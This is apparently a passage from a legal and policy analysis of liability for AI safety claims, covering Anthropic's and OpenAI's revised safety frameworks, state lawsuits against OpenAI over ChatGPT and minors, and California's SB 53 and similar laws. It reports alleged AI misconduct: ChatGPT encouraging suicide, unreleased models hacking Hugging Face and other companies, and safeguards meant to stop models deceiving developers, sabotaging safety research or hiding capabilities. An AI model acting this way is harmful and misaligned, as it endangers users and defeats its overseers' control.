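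The "made for kids" label is closer to a promise, since it is a statement about the video. YouTube introduced it because of the 2019 settlement, as Mondaq's *FTC Puts Content Creators on Notice in $10 Million COPPA Settlement* explains. Even Disney, which has plenty of lawyers, allegedly left it off some videos. *YouTubers Not madeForKids* (2022) examined channels that had posted disturbing videos likely to reach children and found that most did not carry the label. The paper suggests that these channels may have wanted to avoid scrutiny or may not have been aiming at children. It looked at the channels only after the settlement, so it does not show that the case caused any of them to stay silent about their audience.

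A more direct test would compare competitors' safety pages before and after a major case, and check whether their safeguards changed too. A researcher who compared only the wording could mistake a retreat into vague language for greater honesty, or the reverse.

### Whether settlements set a standard for everyone

The optimistic view is that companies learn what the law requires from each other's settlements. Solove and Hartzog made the best-known argument for it in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014). More than fifteen years of FTC privacy enforcement had produced almost no court decisions, because nearly every company settled, but companies studied the settlements to guide their own practices. Solove and Hartzog concluded that the settlements worked much like common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case, and had become the most influential form of privacy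 regulation in the United States. Dishman extends the idea to the states in *Settling Data Protection Law* (2021), treating their joint settlements as a kind of national policymaking without a comprehensive federal privacy law.

Critics doubt that settlements amount to law. *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC “Common Law” of Data Security* points out that the FTC's fifty or so data security settlements were separate agreements with particular companies. The settlement process also differs so much from ordinary litigation that courts would probably have arrived at different rules. In *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act*, Rybnicek and Wright (2014) wanted the agency to publish formal guidelines instead. They were writing about unfair competition, a different part of the same law, but their criticism carried some weight because Wright was an FTC commissioner at the time.

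Both sides seem partly right. Lawyers do read settlements, but a company can agree to terms that the law does not require, and competitors cannot easily tell which ones those are. Collins notes in *FTC Reaches Landmark Settlement Regarding Kids' Privacy* that some of YouTube's duties went beyond COPPA. The states' settlement with Meta has the same problem. A competitor can read the error limits Meta accepted for its age checks, but it does not know whether it may tell parents that its own checks are "reliable" if they exceed those limits.

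A competitor can learn with some confidence that a particular sentence got another company sued, and the easy response is to avoid that sentence. Companies therefore learn more from settlements about what not to write than about how well a safeguard has to work.

### How Anthropic changed its commitments

AI developers weakened several of their published commitments in 2025 and 2026. The most prominent was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its September 2023 framework for catastrophic risks. The policy set capability thresholds for the company's models and listed the safeguards each would need. In the original text, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind.

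A smaller change came in May 2025, when Anthropic first activated the safeguards it calls ASL-3. The security part of that standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. Anthropic's (2026) log of policy versions records an amended footnote that also excluded sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but an employee who can get at a model's files is not a minor threat, and the company narrowed the standard just as it had to meet it.

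Anthropic removed the pause commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. It now publishes a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments", and reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. The company also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost.

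Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put more weight on flaws in the old design. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with certain weapons, because it got many teams to work on the same goal. But the next level of safeguards seemed out of reach without a pause that might last years. Staff have a reason to conclude that a model is safe if admitting it is dangerous means stopping work, and Karnofsky thought the prospect of a pause was distorting the company's risk assessments.

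Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. One of them wrote in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The critic argued that if Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked, it had never committed to anything. Karnofsky answered that the policy had always allowed revisions, including when competitors did not follow similar rules, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a stronger commitment.

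This dispute resembles the one over fine print in consumer cases. Openly changing a policy does not by itself make the earlier version false. But if staff assured people that a promise was firm, a clause allowing the company to withdraw it may not have corrected that impression. A regulator would still have to show that the impression mattered to consumers. The people who complained were mostly followers of AI safety, some of whom said that others had based career decisions on the promise.

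Anthropic has since done some of what it no longer promises to do. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic also met one of its nonbinding goals early. It had aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that would match or beat the hundreds of outsiders in its reward program, and it finished in October 2026.

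A softer promise may even have made one admission easier. In a November 2026 filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met a threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress, based on the models it expected to build. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that a document issued a day earlier had assessed, with some uncertainty, that the company's newest model did not meet the threshold. Anthropic could have waited for clearer evidence, and a company that had to stop training at the threshold would have had a strong reason to wait. This fits Karnofsky's argument, but one case is a weak test, and nobody outside Anthropic can hold it to a pause that it is free to end.

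### How OpenAI changed its commitments

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which plays a similar role, in April 2025. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that the revision made OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on what its competitors did. The framework also stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further for a particular use. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" but was glad overall to see the update.

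In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said the revision sharpened its focus on the most important risks and strengthened its requirements for reducing them. The *Preparedness Framework*'s central promise is that OpenAI will not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to models that act against their developers' wishes. But OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the critique concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That omission would also make it hard for a regulator to prove the promise false.

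By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework again. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, was close to the framework's highest threshold for hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI considered the document out of date because models were reaching thresholds it had mostly imagined in 2023. Rewriting a rule just as it starts to apply is a reasonable cause for suspicion, but OpenAI also spent money on safeguards. It added monitoring, paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of one type of training on hold. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. The company was therefore still applying the framework while revising it.

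### Whether fear of liability explains the changes

There is no good evidence that fear of liability caused any of these changes. Anthropic and OpenAI gave other reasons, and competition explains much of what they did. The Wall Street Journal blamed competitive pressure for Anthropic's rewrite. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought this was oversimplified but did not think it was wrong. The timing also makes the cases described earlier less likely causes. OpenAI's 2025 revision and Anthropic's version 3.0 both came before the first New Mexico verdict against Meta, and well before the states sued OpenAI. After the states sued, OpenAI still published a new account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November 2026.

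However, a company worried about being sued over its promises would be unwise to say so, and one development looks like legal caution. As governments began to require safety frameworks, both developers wrote separate documents for their legal duties. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its scaling policy. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May, explaining that its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law. Separating the documents could simply be good organization, since regulators want particular information in a particular form. It also lets a company keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that regulators will check most closely.

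The clearest support for the theory comes from Karnofsky, though it concerns reputation rather than law. He complained that people treated any loosening of the policy as dishonorable, and wrote that if he had viewed later changes that way, he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" policy in the first place. A developer that expects to be penalized for withdrawing any promise has the same reason to promise less at the start.

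### A duty to publish

The usual remedy is a law that requires companies to publish their safeguards, so they can't avoid liability by saying nothing. Several governments have passed such laws for frontier AI. In the messaging app example, the law would remove the last row of the table. That would matter most when penalties are very high, because companies would otherwise choose to say nothing.

Securities law offers some evidence that this kind of duty gets companies to say more. A company selling shares to the public has to disclose the risks to investors. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October 2026 filing devoted 93 of its 335 pages to these risks. The company warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Developers don't usually include such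 warnings in their advertising.

But Anthropic can truthfully warn that its safeguards might fail without promising any particular safeguard, and securities law rewards companies for listing everything that could go wrong. A long list of risks is also poor evidence of candor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the same filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

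The larger weakness of a duty to publish is that companies can meet it with vague promises. The messaging company could comply by publishing that its filter "helps to limit unwanted contact". An AI developer could publish a framework in which it promises to reduce risks "sufficiently" and reserves the right to change its mind. If the law punishes broken promises but does not set their minimum content, the developer with the most specific framework takes the greatest legal risk, and its competitors can see that vaguer promises are safer.

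Lawmakers could set the minimum themselves, as the states did when they put error limits for age checks into Meta's settlement. That is much harder for severe AI risks, because Anthropic found that even its own tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. A more modest rule would require developers to publish which tests they ran on each model and the results, including failures. A past result is harder to soften than a promise, and anyone with access to the developer's records could check the report. The developer would still have some control over how good the results looked, unless someone else chose the tests.

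## The first cases over AI chatbots and minors

On 14 October 2026, eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI in their own courts over what it had told people about ChatGPT. Each relied on its own consumer protection laws, as New Mexico had against Meta. Florida had already sued in June. Texas sued on 23 October, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, and California in November, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

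The eight states coordinated but chose to sue separately. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reported that Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, wanted Nebraska parents on a Nebraska jury. Separate suits are expensive for OpenAI, which has to defend the same statements before many judges. They are also risky for the states, because juries may interpret those statements differently, and a Kansas jury could find them deceptive while an Iowa jury does not.

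### The claims and the conduct

Florida's 83-page complaint opens with a screenshot from ChatGPT's page on parental controls, which describes the product as "Built with safety in mind." The state's reply begins "Not so," according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). The table compares this and other claims with the conduct that the states say contradicts them.

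| Safety claim | State | Conduct said to contradict it | Main legal grounds | Remedy sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Built with safety in mind" | Florida | Encouraging suicide, helping mass shooters, collecting minors' data without parental oversight | Florida's deceptive practices law, fraud, negligence, strict liability, public nuisance | Up to $10,000 per violation, damages, surrender of profits, an end to calling ChatGPT safe |
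| "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Florida | False and invented answers | As above | As above |
| ChatGPT puts safety first | Nebraska, West Virginia | Coaching users to kill themselves or harm others | Consumer protection laws; in Nebraska also a law on online design for children | Penalties and court-ordered safeguards |
| ChatGPT is safe | Iowa | Dangerous medical advice, encouragement of suicide and violence | Consumer Fraud Act | Penalties and court-ordered safeguards |
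| ChatGPT is safe | Arkansas | Hiding its risks | Consumer protection law | $10,000 per violation and a pause in testing advanced models |
| ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing | The eight October states | AI agents that hacked other companies | Consumer protection laws | Penalties and court-ordered safeguards |

The quotations from the Florida case come from the *Complaint* (2026) by the Florida Attorney General's Office, and the penalties and ten counts come from PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026) reported the "safety first" allegation in Nebraska, and Schulz's *AG McCuskey Sues Makers Of ChatGPT For Violating Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reported it in West Virginia. Arkansas's demands come from Stan's *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (2026).

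By itself, "Built with safety in mind" is close to puffery, because it describes what the developers were thinking about. However, it appears on a page for parents deciding whether to let a child use the product, and the FTC interprets a phrase in the context of the whole page. Florida will also need evidence of what those developers knew. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. If the warnings exist in writing, they would provide that evidence, as Meta's internal presentations did for New Mexico.

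A LinkedIn post about ChatGPT helping to keep teenagers safe by default is a more promising target for Florida. "By default" refers to settings, which an investigator can check by opening a teenager's account. The state also objects that OpenAI's advertisements show ChatGPT running a 2,000-acre farm and helping people manage their healthcare but don't disclose that it makes mistakes. OpenAI will presumably reply that it warns users about mistakes elsewhere, but those warnings, like any fine print, may not correct the impression the advertisements gave.

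The claim about safety testing is the closest to a frontier safety framework. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT is adequately tested while undermining safety for profit. Idaho even alleged "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". That threat may help justify a strong remedy, but Idaho still has to connect it to something OpenAI told consumers and explain why it mattered to them. That connection is much easier to make for a parent's worry about suicide coaching than for an agent's attack on another company.

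Most of the states do not rely on deception alone. West Virginia also alleges unsafe design and reckless deployment, according to News and Sentinel's *West Virginia joins seven states suing OpenAI over alleged risks to children* (2026). A jury could therefore dismiss "safety first" as puffery and still find OpenAI liable. Some of the remedies may also require these other theories. If OpenAI's only offense were a false statement, a court could order it to correct the statement, but a pause in testing advanced models would be hard to justify.

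Florida also wants OpenAI to change its conduct. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* says the state has asked for an order barring the company from collecting minors' data unless it gives notice, gets parental consent and offers a way to opt out. That order would be easier to enforce than a ban on calling ChatGPT safe, because OpenAI could comply with the ban just by changing its wording.

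Florida and Texas also sued Altman personally. Florida alleges that he chose which ChatGPT features went into production, and he made the "Ph.D. level experts" claim himself. Personal liability would give an executive a reason to check such claims even if the company could afford the penalty.

### What is alleged and what is established

By early December 2026, no court had decided whether any of these statements was deceptive. In its complaint, Florida makes its allegations about OpenAI's public statements from "personal knowledge" and all others "upon information and belief", the usual legal phrase for what a plaintiff believes but has not yet proved. OpenAI can hardly deny that it published the statements, but what ChatGPT did, how often it did it and who knew have not yet been established.

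Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Iowa's petition cites suits by parents who allege that ChatGPT encouraged their child to commit suicide, or told their son that a combination of drugs was safe before it killed him. These accusations are serious, but citing them in another lawsuit does not prove them. Florida likewise relies on the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. If the transcripts are authentic, they can show exactly what the chatbot wrote, a record investigators usually lack for conversations between two people. That would not establish that the conversations caused the death, but a deception claim does not require proving that they did.

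The best-established conduct in these cases has little to do with children. Carolino (2026), in *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*, reported that the attorneys general pointed to OpenAI's own admissions about models going rogue and agents hacking into companies. The states don't need a whistleblower to prove those incidents, but they must also show that OpenAI's statements led ordinary users to expect something better, and their case is weaker on that point.

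The attorneys general can overclaim as well. West Virginia's attorney general, J.B. McCuskey, said, "There is no age verification and there are no guardrails" for conversations about suicide, school shootings or self-harm. Because the second claim is absolute, OpenAI could disprove it with a single working guardrail. Iowa's petition, as Opsahl describes it, accuses OpenAI of failing to provide "proper" warnings or restrictions, a claim that is much easier to support.

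### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI says it has already built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Levy (2026) describes them in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and anyone under 18 needs permission from a parent or guardian. The version for teenagers has safeguards "designed to reduce exposure" to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and explicit content. ChatGPT suggests breaks during long sessions, and outside experts review the company's policies and the model's behavior. In June, OpenAI had responded to Florida's lawsuit by citing age prediction, default protections for minors and tools for parents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026).

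Like Meta's ban on children under 13, OpenAI's age limit is only a rule, and Florida alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in the state are under 13. A state would struggle to prove "designed to reduce exposure" false, because it is worded carefully, much like the hypothetical messaging app's "helps to limit unwanted contact". But OpenAI cannot use a cautious sentence from October to defend a bolder one that parents read in the spring.

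OpenAI also said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. Both figures may well be right without contradicting the allegations. The average can be low even if some teenagers, the ones the states are worried about, use ChatGPT for hours. If 95 teenagers spend five minutes a day on it and five spend three hours, the average is still under 14 minutes. And a teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework may also confide in it at night.

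Altman told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for the technology's benefits, a remark that could help either side. Bird, Iowa's attorney general, quoted it at the press conference and said that the attorneys general refuse to accept that. The remark makes OpenAI look callous about harm to children. It is also a public admission that things will go wrong, and OpenAI could cite it as evidence that the company never promised perfection. Few parents choosing an app for a 14-year-old will have read Politico, so the remark probably does little to qualify what they read on a page about safety.

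Timing may be OpenAI's better defense. The company introduced its version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations, and Fortune noted that all the incidents in the suits may predate it. The timing wouldn't excuse earlier false claims, since a statement has to be true when the company makes it. But it would weaken the case for a court order, because a judge deciding what OpenAI must change will want to know what ChatGPT does now.

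The states answered that it is far from clear that the new version is any less dangerous. About a week before they sued, Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, reported that some of the new protections do not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it can offer teenagers a safe product. OpenAI made more definite claims than "safety first" when it launched a product specifically for teenagers, and outsiders such as Common Sense Media can test those claims sooner and without a subpoena.

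### When a failure makes a claim false

The filter in the hypothetical messaging app follows fixed rules, so if one adult who registers as 14 can message a child, any adult can do the same, and a single test is enough to reveal a lasting flaw. A chatbot, however, may answer the same message with a helpline number one time and something appalling the next, partly by chance and partly because of what came earlier in the conversation. One bad conversation proves that a safeguard can fail, but provides very little evidence of how often it does.

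Suppose that a developer tells parents "we direct users in crisis to help". The safeguard fails once in every 10,000 risky conversations, and users have one million such conversations a month:

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 failures a month

That is 1,200 failures a year, any of which could end in a death, even though the safeguard works 99.99% of the time. A state could fill a complaint with terrible transcripts, and the developer could still truthfully reply that its safeguard almost always works.

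The claim is probably not false at that rate. It describes what the system does, a reasonable parent knows that software sometimes fails, and one failure in 10,000 is rare. If the developer had written "we always direct users in crisis to help", the first failure would have disproved it. If the safeguard failed in one of every ten conversations, it would fail 100,000 times a month, and the original sentence would be false on any sensible reading. The law does not specify where between those two rates the claim becomes false. A workable test is whether parents would decide differently if the developer printed the failure rate next to the claim. Most probably would not at one in 10,000, but many would at one in 100.

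The kind of failure also matters. A chatbot that only omits a helpline has failed to do what the sentence describes. But if it coaches a child in suicide, as the states allege ChatGPT did, the sentence about help is barely relevant, because the parent relied on a broader implied claim that the product would not make a crisis worse. The parent would tolerate far fewer failures of that kind.

Some users can also face a much higher risk than the average. Suppose that 90 of the 100 monthly failures happen in the 10,000 longest conversations. The failure rate in those conversations is 0.9%, or about one in 111, while in all the others it is one in 99,000. If failures are independent, a teenager who has 90 of these long conversations over a few months has a 56% chance of at least one failure. The overall rate is still one in 10,000, but the claim would be badly misleading for the users it is about.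 Because the claim is addressed to people worried about a crisis, a court that followed the FTC's policy should ask how it applies to them, not to someone who mentions a bad day once.

These calculations require a rate, and the complaints mostly offer examples. Florida's lawyers quote wild statements from a review of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, including a conspiracy theory about school shootings. The quotations show that ChatGPT made such statements, but showing how often would require counting the conversations that contained them. Florida also cites an international study in which chatbots made errors or misrepresented the news in about 45% of answers. That is a rate, and a bad one, but it covers several companies' chatbots answering questions about the news, so it cannot show how often ChatGPT fails a child in distress.

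A small test can provide good evidence if the tester chooses conversations fairly. If the true failure rate were one in 10,000, as a developer might claim, an investigator who held 50 typical risky conversations would have only about a 0.5% chance of seeing a failure. A single failure would therefore be good evidence that the developer's figure is too low. This reasoning does not apply to a transcript that somebody picked out of millions because it was shocking.

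The developer has an advantage that Meta lacked with strangers' private messages, because its own product wrote half of every conversation. If it keeps the logs, a state with a court order could in principle count the failures directly. But someone must first identify the risky conversations, and the developer will probably use software to do it. If the same software triggers the safeguard, any risky conversation it misses will be left out of both the count of risky conversations and the count of failures. The developer could then report a nearly perfect record in good faith. The states would need people to read a random sample of all conversations with teenagers, which is slow and raises privacy problems.

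A developer that has counted 100 failures of a safeguard a month, and knows that most involve its most vulnerable users, has less excuse for describing the safeguard without qualification than one that has never checked. It could easily add that the safeguard is less reliable in long conversations, which would be useful for parents to know.

The failure rate can also affect the penalty, depending on what a jury counts as a violation. Arkansas has a little under 1% of the US population, so if the million risky conversations were spread evenly across the country, the state would see about one failure a month. At $10,000 per violation, a year of failures would cost the developer only about $120,000. If the jury instead counted 100,000 people in Arkansas who had read a false claim, the penalty would be $1 billion. Deception law supports counting the people a false claim affected, as the jury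 did in New Mexico's child safety case, because the offense is the false claim, not the conversation. But if the claim is true, there are no violations, however terrible the 100 conversations were, and the states would have to rely on their theories about unsafe design.

### The FTC's inquiry and the states' investigation

In September 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into how AI chatbots affect children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. As of early December 2026, the agency had not sued OpenAI over minors' safety and appeared not to have published any findings from the inquiry. The inquiry is separate from the demands about security incidents that the agency sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026.

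The states were unwilling to wait for federal action. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, complained that most of the more than 150 AI bills Congress had received had not reached even a committee vote, and called it "foolish" to wait. An earlier letter from a large coalition of attorneys general had demanded that AI companies do more to protect vulnerable users. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said at the time that it put "the A.I. giants on notice", according to her office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children*. Where penalties depend on willfulness, a company that has received such a letter will find it difficult to claim in court that nobody told it about the problem.

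New York and California have led a wider investigation of OpenAI. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* reported that New York's subpoena asked about advertising, how the company keeps users engaged, its treatment of minors and older people, and the internal policies that govern its models. These topics cover both what OpenAI told the public and what it did, which a deception case has to compare. The subpoenaed documents could be far more useful than the transcripts now in the complaints, because they may include OpenAI's own measurements of how often its safeguards failed. OpenAI said it was cooperating.

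### Character.AI and the limits of a penalty

Kentucky sued Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, many of them companions. Bloomberg Government regarded the complaint as a template that other states could adapt to their own consumer protection, privacy and children's online safety laws. Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and began trying to sell its platform, so Kentucky's suit is the first test of what such a case can achieve against an AI company with little money.

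Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company, but governments enforcing laws that protect the public are an exception. A state can usually continue its case, win an order about the company's conduct and have a court set the penalty. To collect the money, however, it has to join the other creditors. If the company liquidates, penalties that don't compensate anyone for a loss are paid only after ordinary creditors. For example, if a company has $30 million left for ordinary creditors and owes them $60 million, a state that wins a $100 million penalty receives nothing. Restitution for families who lost money would rank alongside the ordinary debts, so the state would do better to ask for compensation than for a larger fine.

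An order about conduct can matter more than a penalty, but it may not bind a buyer if the company is sold in bankruptcy. Buyers in bankruptcy usually acquire assets free of the seller's debts, and whether they also take on the seller's duties under the order may depend on the terms of the sale and the wording of the order. TikTok's 2019 order stayed in force after a joint venture took over its US business in 2026, but that was not a bankruptcy sale. A state that wants protections for children to survive should therefore ask the bankruptcy court to write them into the sale, including limits on how the buyer may use minors' conversations, which are sensitive and may be among the company's most valuable remaining assets.

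If the buyer keeps the old safety page on the site, the claims on that page become its own, and a state can sue the buyer over them without relying on anything Character.AI did. But the state would have to investigate again, with new test accounts and document demands, while children kept using the service.

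## Laws that punish false statements about frontier AI safeguards

The suits over chatbots and children rely mostly on consumer laws that apply to any product. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws about what developers of the most powerful AI models tell the public about severe risks. These laws require large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it, and they let the state seek fines from those that misdescribe their safeguards.

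### Three laws with similar wording

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says the three laws are so alike that they amount to a national standard in practice (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

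Each law covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws, requires a large developer's framework to cover ten topics. These include the thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors and the risks from models it uses internally. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain why and keep the full version for five years.

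SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. Neither ban applies to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue to fine a developer for violations. Only large developers can be fined, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no penalty under it.

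The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* have the same two bans, exception and limit on who can sue. The table lists the main differences.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but the framework duty starts in January 2028 |
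| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each topic | How the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

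Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028. It sets no later start date for its ban on false statements, so the ban appears to apply from January 2027. New York's words "in detail" may matter more than the larger fines, because without them a developer could describe its approach to a risk in general terms and promise nothing that an investigator could check.

### What these laws add to ordinary deception law

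The state can fine a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework, without identifying a misleading statement or showing that a customer cared about it. The objection that nobody subscribes to a chatbot because of a risk framework therefore does not apply.

That objection could come up again under the ban on false statements, since none of the three laws defines "materially." A developer might argue that a statement is material only if it affects what customers buy. But the ban concerns risks to the public, so a court could reasonably ask whether the statement would matter to the public or to officials.

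SB 53's good-faith exception favors the developer, whereas under the FTC's approach an honest mistake can still be deceptive. A developer that tested a safeguard properly and got a wrong answer would probably escape liability under SB 53 for reporting it. One that never ran the test would struggle to show that its claim was reasonable, however sincerely its staff believed it. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the exception among the amendments to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million.

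The laws also define catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. This definition does not cover a chatbot that encourages many teenagers, one at a time, to harm themselves, so ordinary consumer law still governs OpenAI's claims about parental controls.

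Another weakness is that the developer writes the framework and can change it. The developer has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so for up to a month the public could be reading a promise the developer has already dropped. It is unclear whether leaving the old version online during that time would count as a misleading statement.

A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online explanation of the law, objected that its ban on false statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The law limits this problem by requiring large developers to publish their frameworks and risk assessments. But it doesn't require executives to answer questions in interviews, where a candid but badly phrased answer could create legal trouble. The good-faith exception offers some protection in that situation, which is probably the best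 argument for it.

### Ten and a half minutes of revenue

The maximum fine is very small for the companies that can owe it. Suppose that a developer takes in $50 billion a year:

$50 billion ÷ 525,600 minutes ≈ $95,000 a minute

$1 million ÷ $95,000 ≈ 10.5 minutes

Even the $3 million maximum for a later violation in New York or Illinois equals only about 32 minutes of revenue.

As with the penalties in children's cases, it is better to compare the fine with what the developer gains. The same developer takes in about $137 million a day in revenue. If skipping a promised test lets it release a model a week early, and the model raises revenue by 1% that week, it gains about $9.6 million. With a 0.25 chance of having to pay, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $250,000. California would need to count at least 39 violations for the expected fine to exceed the gain.

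SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation. A developer that repeated a false claim in a model's safety report, a blog post and an interview might face three fines. A court seems less likely to count a separate violation for each person who read the claim, as the jury in New Mexico's privacy case roughly did, because at $1 million per reader the total would be absurd.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher also concludes that the fine does little to deter companies of this size. Her account comes from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and has made the best-known allegation under SB 53.

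### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote in the model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it was "activating the associated safeguards".

The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put some of those safeguards in place before the release. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), these were protections the framework required against a highly capable model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Gallagher adds that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

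OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the framework required the extra protections only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests, but also that the company had no definitive way to measure the ability and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release.

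California could have brought two claims on these facts, one of them that OpenAI misled the public by writing that it was activating the safeguards. OpenAI would have cited page 29 and the good-faith exception. Page 29 is a stronger defense than fine print in an advertisement to parents would be, because readers of a model's safety report tend to be specialists.

The state could also have argued that OpenAI failed to follow its framework. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so an honest misreading of the framework would not be a defense. It could reduce the fine, however, because the amount depends on how severe the violation is. A court would have to decide what the framework meant. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against whoever wrote it. That rule seems sensible here, but SB 53 does not contain it.

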